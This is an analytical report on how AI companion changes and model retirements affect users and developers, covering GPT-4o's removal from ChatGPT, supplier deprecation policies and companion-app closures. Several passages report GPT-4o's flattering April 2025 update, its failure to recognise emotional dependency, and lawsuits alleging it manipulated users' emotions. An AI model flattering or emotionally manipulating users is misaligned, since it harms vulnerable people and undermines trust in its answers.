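The odds are the number of posts that express something, such as anxiety, divided by the number that don't. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before a disruption, a 10.1% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 5.5%. That is a small change in a forum's tone, but some of the additional posts could come from people in serious trouble.

The 45.6% is the gap between disruptions that took away part of the relationship and disruptions that didn't. It does not add to the 11.5%, which is for a disruption with an average mix of features. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full list of 30, the odds of suicidal expression would rise by about 23% after a disruption that took something away and fall by about 15% after one that left the relationship intact. It's hard to see why a mere inconvenience would reduce suicidal expression, which is a reason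 to treat the figures as rough.

The intervals are also a reason for this caution. The one for suicidal expression after an average disruption includes zero, so the data are compatible with no change. Do and colleagues still reported that estimate because it passed their test of direction, which kept a set of estimates in which they expected no more than 5% to have the wrong sign. The intervals for the three largest differences in the table, which are for suicidal thoughts and loneliness, exclude zero. These differences are the study's best evidence that the kind of change matters, though the true differences could be much smaller or larger than the estimates.

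The yes-or-no codes don't distinguish a provider that offered a farewell chat from one that kept the old model running, since both count as having given transition support. Only eight of the original 30 events had any such support, so the 49.2% figure for loneliness is based on at most eight supported events. Companies that help their users through a change may also differ in other ways, such as having treated them better all along.

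The software adds another uncertainty. It was trained to recognise suicidal expression from words and short phrases common on a forum called SuicideWatch. In earlier tests it classified about 90% of texts correctly. If it makes the same mistakes before and after a disruption, they will mostly make the result less precise. But a disruption also changes what people write about, and the software could misclassify a post saying that a company has killed a companion as suicidal. The researchers present their figures as changes in how communities write, not as diagnoses of individuals.

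As expected, language about grief became more intense after disruptions that removed part of the relationship, but surprisingly it became more positive too, by a little over half of its usual day-to-day variation. The intervals for both results include zero, so both changes may be due to chance. The language may also have become more positive because people say kind things about what they have lost. Posts that software labelled joyful increased on the Replika forums as well in the weeks after 3 February 2023, and De Freitas and his colleagues found that many were ironic, affectionate or nostalgic.

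Some of the distress seems to have faded quickly. Loneliness rose more when a provider offered no support, but the difference shrank by almost 4% a day, which would close the gap in about ten days. Stress and depression also fell back faster after the more severe disruptions. Some people may have adjusted, while others may have stopped posting or moved to another app, and it isn't possible to tell which from the forum posts. Suicidal expression showed no clear decline over the two weeks, and data from such a short period can't show much about how users were doing months later.

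The estimates also leave out the benefits of a change, because a 14-year-old who never has a sexual conversation with a chatbot doesn't post about avoiding one. Do and colleagues say that a change can be justified or necessary and still disrupt someone's relationship with their companion. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding how to carry out a change than whether to make it. The results suggest that a provider should preserve the parts of the relationship that the change doesn't need to affect and offer practical help with the rest, neither of which Replika did in February 2023.

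The results for communication are less encouraging. Disruptions that the provider had explained poorly produced no clearly larger jump in any kind of distress than those it had explained well. Expressions of depression then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to well-explained disruptions, which would be about 21% over two weeks, but the interval for that estimate also includes zero. This is weak evidence against the value of warning people, and in an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, forewarning did reduce feelings of loss. Their own model gives each disruption a single date, although users may be upset both when they hear about a change and when it arrives. They also counted a week's warning as adequate if it was clear enough, though a week is not long to prepare for losing a companion of three years.

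## The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT twice, briefly in August 2025 and for good in February 2026. The table shows how much warning ChatGPT users got before each change.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o flattering; OpenAI starts withdrawing it on 28 April | No announcement beforehand |
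| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | None |
| 8–12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Announced on 8 August |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT starts passing some messages to other models | Announced on 2 September as coming "soon" |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ordinary accounts | 15 days |
| 3 April 2026 | Organisations lose GPT-4o in their custom chatbots | At most 64 days |

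### An update that people liked

For the flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI began training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI later concluded that these changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because the results from users were good. It later admitted that it had told people too little in its release notes, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

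It has not always done so promptly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened how long a later model, GPT-5.2, thinks before answering. By mistake, it also shortened the thinking time in the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI recorded both changes in the notes on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

### Removal and return in August 2025

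When GPT-5 reached a user's account, GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from it. Old conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5, so a user who returned to yesterday's chat could get a reply from a different model. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no deprecation period. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that customer support had confirmed in writing in June that no models would be removed. This is one person's account, but it would explain why some people felt misled as well as surprised.

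OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler. Its menu listed models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and Willison explains that many users stayed with the year-old default and missed what newer models could do. GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right model for them. This was a good reason to change the default, but it didn't require taking the old model away from people who wanted it. Within a week OpenAI had found another solution, a setting that showed or hid the additional models.

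OpenAI had also raised a safety concern shortly before the launch, writing that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the post on TikTok, argued that a chatbot should be more careful with people's life decisions, but that someone who already relies on it for advice may be hurt when that help disappears without warning.

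Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relented the day after the launch. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to offer older models. By 12 August every paying user had GPT-4o back by default, but people on the free plan did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever deprecated the model.

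### Lai's study of #Keep4o

Users protested the retirement on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and coded them for ten signs of dependence.

About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed emotional attachment, including a post by someone who wrote that a companion named Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. About 6% expressed both. Most posts, 59%, showed none of the ten signs. The totals are hard to reconcile, because Lai reports 611 posts with at least one sign, while the practical and emotional groups together contain only about 501.

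Lai then asked why private losses had turned into a public campaign. Lai used software to search each post for words about losing a choice and grade those words from indirect mentions to coercive terms such as "forced". The software also searched for demands about rights, consent or having a say, and separately for the language of grief, attachment and betrayal.

| Wording about loss of choice | Posts | Demanding rights | Expressing grief, attachment or betrayal |
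|---|---|---|---|
| None or indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned losing a choice in any way were nearly twice as likely as the rest to demand rights (27.7% against 14.9%). They also expressed grief more often (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. The margin of error also allows for a real difference of more than double, so the study does not rule out a link between lost choice and grief.

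The link with rights depends heavily on the last row of the table, where 16 of 31 posts demanded rights. A handful of people may have written those 16 posts. The ten most active accounts produced 28% of the whole sample, one of them posting 79 times, but Lai calculated the margins of error as if a different person had written each post. The two measures are also close in meaning, since writing that a company forced a model on you is close to complaining about consent. Lai calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, but the study can show only that the two kinds of language tend to appear together.

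Lai also acknowledges that the posts come from one platform, one language and nine days, that people write for an audience on X, and that the word search missed many posts that human readers would have counted. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to use the campaign's hashtag, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general. The study is most useful for its detail, which shows that people who had built work around the model and people who had befriended it joined the same protest, and that some of them objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to the result.

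### Other models answer in its place

Paying users who selected GPT-4o after August did not always get it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

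Later that month, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system for "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models for single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Emotional topics are a much broader category than acute distress. For example, a man who writes about his late father on the anniversary of the death is discussing an emotional topic but may not be in danger.

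TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn off the rerouting and could not easily tell when it happened. OpenAI had a reason not to offer an off switch, since the people most at risk might be the first to use it. But a visible label on each rerouted reply would have left the safeguard in place and spared people from wondering why their companion had changed.

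### The final removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

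Fifteen days is short notice after a promise of plenty. OpenAI now gives two weeks as an example of the short notice developers may get for preview models, which it advises against relying on for critical work. Altman did warn in August that the model's future depended on usage, but he gave no date, and subscribers could not see the usage figures.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o longer than other users, until 3 April, inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose). Everyone kept their old conversations, but newer models would generate any further replies.

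### How many people 0.1% might be

OpenAI did not say which users it counted when it reported that 0.1% still chose GPT-4o. Willison puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. ChatGPT probably had more users by January, which would raise the estimate.

However, a daily percentage may well refer to daily users. If half of the weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, the figure falls to 350,000. The percentage could also refer only to paying users, since only they could choose GPT-4o on an individual account. If 5% of weekly users pay, 0.1% of those paying users is 35,000. The half and the 5% are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimate depends on which group the percentage refers to. OpenAI's sentence most naturally refers to all users on a given day, which suggests a few hundred thousand people.

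If that reading is correct, the percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it. With 5% of users paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a campaign petition made a similar objection. The petition argued that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all.

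The objection is convincing for free users, because the figure can't show what they preferred. It is less convincing for subscribers, because someone who badly wanted GPT-4o would presumably have made the extra click. But a daily count also misses people who used the model once or twice a week, and it gives each user the same weight, however much they needed the model. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and organise what they wanted to say.

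### Safety and the lawsuits

量子位 reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025 and that plaintiffs filed seven more cases together in November, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. The model's retirement does not confirm these allegations. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its January announcement or give safety as a reason for the removal.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon wanted the model gone. In November 2025 Roon called it "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its training had not made it behave as it should, and hoped it would die soon. Roon later apologised for the wording but still argued that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it, a view that treats their campaign as a symptom of the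 problem.

This argument has some merit, since users' approval had also helped get the flattering update released in April. But it goes too far if it discounts everyone who liked the model. The person with the creative business may have found it better for the job, and outsiders can't easily tell from a protest whether a model flattered its defenders or helped them.

If safety was an unstated motive, OpenAI acted on it selectively, because it kept the model available to organisations for another seven weeks and to developers for much longer. That could still make sense if the danger lay mainly in long personal conversations, which are more common in ordinary accounts than in a company's custom chatbot. The later cutoffs fit OpenAI's stated reasons just as well, since organisations need more time to rebuild their tools.

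### What users won in August

The campaign had its only success in August 2025. A petition to keep GPT-4o, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement and had 23,930 by October 2026, 量子位 reports. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, but OpenAI did not change its decision.

The requests became more modest. A petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release the model's weights for non-commercial research, but it had only 472 signatures by October. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under an open licence or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. Anthropic had already made a similar promise for its own models. The coalition cited OpenAI's 2024 safety report, which rated GPT-4o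 a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Roon's objection concerns the model's effect on the person talking to it, which those ratings don't measure.

Users arguably had a voice in the August reversal. They complained, many of them to Altman by name, and within about a day he answered and gave subscribers the model back. OpenAI says their complaints also influenced the design of the next two models. But a company can listen carefully to its users and still retire a model, as OpenAI decided to do six months later.

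The less flattering interpretation is that OpenAI did users a favour. It chose who would get the model back, and Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* complained that the model was now behind a $20-a-month subscription. Altman never said how much usage would be enough to keep it. According to 量子位, OpenAI also did not reply to the campaign's later requests.

Later events fit the second interpretation better. Even the apology was limited. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reported that Turley called it "a miss" not to have kept GPT-4o "at least in the interim". Subscribers had won about six more months, which is valuable to anyone with a business to reorganise, but they had no say in when those months would end and no way to hold OpenAI to its promise of notice.

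### Later retirements in ChatGPT

OpenAI gave clearer and longer notice before retiring some later models. On 28 May 2026 it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90, according to its release notes. By then only paying users could use either model, and they had to find it in the settings. The company did not explain why o3 got three times as much notice as GPT-4.5, or six times as much as GPT-4o.

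OpenAI still retired other models with less ceremony. Its release note on the retirement of GPT-5.1 is dated 11 March 2026, the day the models disappeared, and OpenAI moved existing conversations to their successors. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on 14 October. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, enterprise and education customers can turn some older models back on for a limited time while they adapt.

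### GPT-4o in the API

Reports about the end of GPT-4o disagree because several versions share the name. In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw one called chatgpt-4o-latest, which handled only text chat. VentureBeat gave the date as 16 February 2026 and corrected an early version of its story, which had said that uses beyond chat would also be affected. The withdrawal came within days of GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, so it was easy to conclude that no version of GPT-4o was still available.

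Developers could still use dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024. A determined ChatGPT user could reach these through another company's app or with a little programming. But OpenAI had kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT into 2025, and the coalition wants the version from March of that year, so these users might not have found the companion they remembered.

Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the May 2024 snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Microsoft, which hosts GPT-4o for its own customers, set different dates. An answer on Microsoft Learn gives 31 March 2026 for standard deployments of the May and August snapshots, and 1 October for other deployments.

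The last two GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's own API are still running in December 2026, ten months after ChatGPT's users lost the model. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Digital Matters points out that developers got three months' notice and that OpenAI gave no reason.

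## API retirements and revised terms of service

When OpenAI shuts down the last GPT-4o snapshots on its API in January 2027, many of the people affected will be users of products that other companies have built on that API, such as a tutoring site or a tool that summarises hospital letters. The developer of such a product has an agreement with OpenAI, but its users usually have one only with the developer.

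### How a program comes to depend on one model

Each time a program calls a model through an API, it sends the model's name along with the developer's instructions and the user's text. Some names, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refer to a single dated snapshot. Developers call using such a name "pinning."

Providers sometimes keep other model names, like OpenAI's chat-latest, but change which model they refer to. According to the changelog for its Gemini API, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Programs that used the name switched models both times, even though their developers had changed nothing.

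A developer who pins a model version can test it once and expect it to behave in much the same way until the supplier retires it, after which the program's requests fail. A program that uses a name the supplier can switch to a newer version keeps running, but it may start behaving differently when the supplier makes the switch.

Developers can't always tell which model names a retirement covers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted a notice that listed only dated names and asked whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would keep working. OpenAI's list gives 11 December 2026 as the end date for both gpt-5-mini and its dated name, a day later than the date the developer quoted.

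Developers tailor their instructions to one model, as the copywriter did, and write code that expects replies in a certain format. Changing the model's name in the code takes one line, but baeke.info (2026) points out that a new model may write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out data the program needs or use its tools in a different order. These changes may not crash the program, so users may notice them before the developer does.

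Small differences in a model's output matter most when a program acts on it. One company based its system's decisions mainly on the output of a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, it told Google that even minor shifts in the output posed a serious risk, and asked how long it could keep using the preview. Relying on a preview was itself risky, since suppliers commonly withdraw previews at short notice.

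A supplier can also remove a control that developers relied on. The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, and developers often set it low so that similar requests get similar replies. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which now returns an error if a request includes it. The company recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Google had deprecated the same setting in July.

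Developers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, lose more when it is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from, so anyone with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January 2027. They can't train a replacement on the same self-service platform after 6 January, when OpenAI closes it to new training. As of May 2026, Microsoft, which hosts the same model, planned to keep existing fine-tuned versions running until October 2027.

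### Who hears about a retirement

OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. Anthropic does the same for its own API, but tells customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform to look up the retirement date themselves. Microsoft writes to the subscription owner. None of these policies requires developers to tell the people who use their products.

People who use a model through an intermediary can get less notice of its retirement than the intermediary does. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other firms' models, normally emails its customers 14 days before a retirement, though it may adjust this period to fit the schedules of suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who has built an app on DigitalOcean must then decide whether to tell anyone else.

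Some of these customers aren't programmers. Make sells a service that lets customers automate office tasks by assembling workflows from ready-made parts. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless the customer chose another model. If the person who set up the workflow has left the business, the remaining staff may not know what the warning refers to.

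Leaving the decision to the developer makes sense because the developer knows what the product does and can often replace the model without anyone noticing. Few people want an email each time a recipe app changes supplier. But this works only if the developer has enough time to test the replacement, and suppliers give very different amounts of notice.

### What the suppliers promise

The table compares the retirement policies of five companies as of the dates shown. Google has two rows because it offers Gemini through the Gemini API and Google Cloud, which have separate rules. Amazon has two because AWS changed its policy for Bedrock in *Model lifecycle*. Bedrock offers Amazon's own models and those of other companies.

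| Supplier | Policy as of | Minimum lifetime | Notice | Extended access | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 Nov 2026 | None stated | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Dedicated capacity in some cases | Safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 3 Dec 2026 | An earliest retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after release | 60 days | None stated | Covers only publicly released models |
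| Google, Gemini API | 13 Oct 2026 | None stated in the changelog | Varies by model | Some requests go to a newer model | None stated in the changelog |
| Google Cloud | 27 May 2026 | An earliest date for some models | Date announced after the next stable version comes out | None stated | Minimum period covers only services listed in the terms |
| Microsoft Azure | 18 May 2026 | 18 months; 12 for some models | Date set at launch; email 60 days before, or 30 for previews | No extensions; many customers move to a newer model automatically | Security or compliance |
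| AWS Bedrock, models launched before 7 Sept 2026 | 4 Nov 2026 | 12 months | 6 months | Last 3 months or more of the notice period, possibly at a higher price | Private deals with the model's maker |
| AWS Bedrock, later models | 14 Nov 2026 | An earliest date for some models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others | None stated | Private deals; GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |

A longer notice period doesn't always give developers more time to test. Microsoft's customers can look up a retirement date 18 months ahead, but they can usually try the official replacement only in the last 90 days or so. Microsoft says that if it named a replacement earlier, a better one might appear before customers needed it. This concern is reasonable when models improve so quickly. Developers could still use the early notice to collect test cases.

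Anthropic's 60 days' notice is shorter than OpenAI's six months, but Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each model. A developer who starts using Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026 knows that Anthropic doesn't plan to retire it before 9 November 2027. The published date helps less with older models. Claude Haiku 4.5's passed on 15 October 2026, so Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time and shut it down 60 days later.

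In January and June 2025, Anthropic announced retirements about six months ahead. But its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice, so developers can now reasonably treat the minimum notice period as the normal one.

OpenAI does not always give six months' notice. It is shutting down GPT-4.1 on three months' notice, as with GPT-4o, although neither is a preview or one of the specialised variants that OpenAI gives as examples. Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as GPT-4.1's retirement date on Azure, three months before OpenAI's own date, so customers there had to move sooner.

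Providers can also postpone a retirement. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, in September 2026 the company moved the retirement of one image model from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. The delay helps developers who were behind schedule, but not those who had already rushed to meet the original date.

### What the terms leave to the supplier

Suppliers can change their terms as well as their models. AWS promises at least 12 months of availability for every model launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026. It has dropped this general minimum for later models, so customers have to check each model's card instead. AWS doesn't explain the change in its policy. The reason may be that a host can't easily promise a model for longer than its maker wants to supply it, which would also explain why GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's rules.

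AWS did at least keep the earlier terms for models that customers had already chosen, but its list of retirements contains unexplained exceptions. In Mumbai and London, Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered its notice period on 10 October 2026 and reached its end date on 13 November, after 34 days rather than six months.

Most suppliers also reserve the right to retire models faster. OpenAI can shorten its notice for "safety or compliance concerns", and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement. The flattering version of GPT-4o showed why they need this power. But the supplier decides what counts as a concern, and neither policy commits it to telling customers when it has used the exception.

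Google Cloud puts its minimum period in the contract. Its *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to a section of the terms called "Discontinuation of Services", which applies only to the services it lists, so a developer has to check the list before relying on the period. Contract and consumer law can limit what such terms allow, but a small developer is unlikely to go to court over a few weeks of access to a model.

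A model can become more expensive before it is retired. For many older models on Bedrock, the maker can set a higher price after the first three months of the notice period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during this stage as $6 per million tokens (pieces of text, often whole words) of input and $30 per million of output. Both prices are twice what Anthropic charged at launch. Charging more for an old model is defensible if running it ties up computers that could serve more people with a new one, but it most hurts people who can't switch quickly.

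Some customers lose access to a model before its official retirement date. Once a model on Bedrock enters its notice period, AWS may cut off a customer who hasn't used it for 15 days. A reading tool that a school uses only in term time could stop working over the summer, months before the date its developer had planned for. Microsoft can refuse new customers in a particular region to protect the service for existing ones, so a developer expanding abroad may be unable to use the same model there.

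These policies are still much more generous than the 15 days that ChatGPT's subscribers got before they lost GPT-4o.

### Google sends requests to newer models

Google can retire a model without making programs fail, at least at first, by continuing to accept requests that use the old name and passing them to a newer model. Google's changelog records several such changes in 2026, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the changelog that runs into December, contains four more announcements. The table leaves out previews and a model that makes videos.

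| Model | General release | Requests go to another model from | Time available | Notice in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 days | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 days | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 days | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 63 days | 14 days |

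Google had released all of these models as finished products, so developers had good reason to build on them. Before shutting down Gemini 2.0 on 1 June 2026, Google recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as a replacement. Developers who took that advice were using another model four months later, whether or not they had tested it.

Google had reasons for the changes. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less than 3.5 Flash, which it replaced, and Google had designed it partly in response to complaints that the earlier model wrote too much. Google also says it needs capacity for both old and new work. In September it gave this reason for limiting Gemini 2.5 to developers who had used it before, and added that the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice", which it gave on 2 November.

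Sending requests to a newer model works well when it behaves like the old one. The replacements for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash don't accept some settings that worked before, so an old program could fail after the switch. Gemini 4 Carbon, the replacement for Argon, costs the same per token but may use more tokens on a hard task. Google therefore warned developers to check their spending limits and how long their programs wait for an answer.

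The replacement may also do a worse job. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*, Nervli complained that Google's chosen successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to look things up unless told to, and so gave outdated or invented answers. Nervli used the same model to translate part of the complaint and found it worked well for that. This is one user's experience, but it shows why a supplier can't choose a good replacement for everyone.

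Whether a program should stop or carry on with an untested model depends on what the program does. A blind person who uses an app to read the labels on tins would probably prefer a slightly different model to no app. A clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages might be safer if the program stopped and a nurse took over. Microsoft lets many of its customers choose whether to move when a new default version comes out, move when the old version retires, or let the program stop. Google could have offered a similar choice without keeping any model for longer.

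In July 2026 Gemini 2.5 also became unavailable by mistake, about three months before the earliest retirement date Google had published. Developers who called it received the message that it was "no longer available". In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's forum, one developer reported a "massive production outage" and another said their application had stopped working completely. A student had based a bachelor's thesis on the model. Google reversed the change and apologised. A notice period would not have prevented the disruption, but a program that could switch to a second supplier would have kept working.

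### OpenAI ends its contract with Cursor

A developer can also lose access to a model that remains available to everyone else. Cursor is a programming tool that lets people choose between models from several companies. In late August 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company that makes Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the tool. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) gave the planned date as 12 November.

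OpenAI said it was cutting off Cursor because it could not trust Cursor's owner, SpaceX, to respect its terms of service. Reuters reported the statement, which appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a contract that Musk's company X had broken, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms.

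If a new owner has broken agreements before, a supplier has a legitimate reason to act before another breach. But OpenAI was acting on what it expected SpaceX to do, and it also sells Codex, a programming tool that competes with Cursor. Its stated concern and its commercial interest both favored the decision, so the decision alone isn't evidence of which mattered more.

The AI Downside, which collects criticism of AI and is not a neutral source, puts Cursor's paying users at about a million. These users had not broken any terms. They could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by getting their own API key and paying OpenAI directly, or they could switch to a rival's model. Their loss was therefore smaller than that of someone whose AI companion disappears, though those who paid OpenAI directly had a second bill on top of what they paid for Cursor.

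OpenAI gave about eleven weeks' notice, which The AI Downside reports was the longest the contract allowed. That is longer than Anthropic's standard notice period for retiring a model. Cursor's users had this time to adapt because of a contract they had no part in negotiating and had probably never seen. The users of Janitor AI, one of the cases Do and colleagues list, were in a similar position.

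### Sixty days for a small tool

Suppose a charity runs an app that rewrites hospital letters in plain language for people with learning disabilities. One developer works on it 10 hours a week, and a nurse spends 4 hours a week checking its summaries. The charity learns that the app's model will stop working in 60 days.

The app asks the model to begin each summary with a line headed "What to do", then displays that line in large type and reads it aloud. The current model always uses that heading. A new one sometimes writes "Next steps" instead, so the app finds nothing to display and shows an empty box. The new model also turns "Stop taking this tablet on Monday" into a suggestion to discuss the tablet with a doctor. Users may not spot this change by checking the original letter, because the app is for people who find the letter hard to read.

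The charity therefore wants to test two possible replacements on 150 old letters. The hours in the table are invented.

| Step (invented figures) | Developer's hours | Nurse's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find every part of the app that uses the model | 4 | 0 |
| Remove names from 150 old letters and note what each summary must include | 10 | 10 |
| Run both models and check 300 summaries, at 3 minutes each | 4 | 15 |
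| Rewrite the instructions and the code that reads the replies | 24 | 0 |
| Check 150 new summaries from the better model | 4 | 7.5 |
| Try the new version with ten users | 12 | 5 |
| Switch users over gradually and watch for mistakes | 12 | 2.5 |
| Total needed | 70 | 40 |
| Available in 60 days | 86 | 34 |

The developer has time to spare, but the nurse is 6 hours short. At 4 hours a week, her part takes ten weeks, so the charity would finish about ten days after the old model stopped. An extra programmer wouldn't help, because the delay comes from checking medical information.

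The charity could test only the replacement that its supplier recommends. This would save the nurse 7.5 hours and cut her total to 32.5 hours, just within the deadline. But the charity would never find out whether another company's model was better for its users. If the second check found a serious mistake and the nurse had to repeat the check, she would run out of time anyway.

She would have about 52 hours with three months' notice, enough for the full plan and one repeated check, but only 8 hours with 14 days' notice, enough only to check one set of summaries. These estimates depend on someone reading the email the day it arrives and on neither of them going on holiday.

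The next retirement would be easier because the charity could reuse its 150 letters, saving the developer and the nurse 10 hours each. It would still take 60 hours of the developer's time and 30 of the nurse's, and the charity would have to repeat this work roughly every year if its supplier retires models about a year after release. If the charity had built its app on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was available for 56 days, it would still have been testing when Google began sending the app's requests to another model.

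## Closures through company failure or legal orders

Developers can usually replace a model that disappears. But when a companion service closes, its users lose the app, the character and their account together, and the company may soon have no staff to answer complaints.

### Soulmate and Moxie

In September 2023, the companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's notice that it was closing. Jaime Banks, who studies communication, questioned 58 of them around the time of the shutdown. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that some of them grew distant from their character in advance, while others explained to it what was about to happen. One planned a final scene in which they and the character would sit on a sofa holding hands until the servers shut down. Most described the loss as both emotional and technical, and some thought of it as a death,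 figuratively or literally.

The charity with the hospital letters wanted notice to give it time to find a good replacement. A user who wants to say goodbye may need only a few days, provided that the character still answers during them. But the 58 users had agreed to talk about a painful event, so their accounts can't show how most of Soulmate's users reacted.

Moxie was a small talking robot for children, made by the American company Embodied. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through. Moxie's conversations depended on online servers, so shutting them down would leave families who had spent hundreds of dollars with a robot that could no longer talk with their child. Embodied then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets a family run the robot from a home computer.

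OpenMoxie helps only some families, because a parent has to install it and arrange access to a language model from a company such as OpenAI. The robot then depends on that company, which can retire the model. If that happens, the parent can switch to another model, which was impossible while Embodied ran the service.

### Character.AI runs out of money

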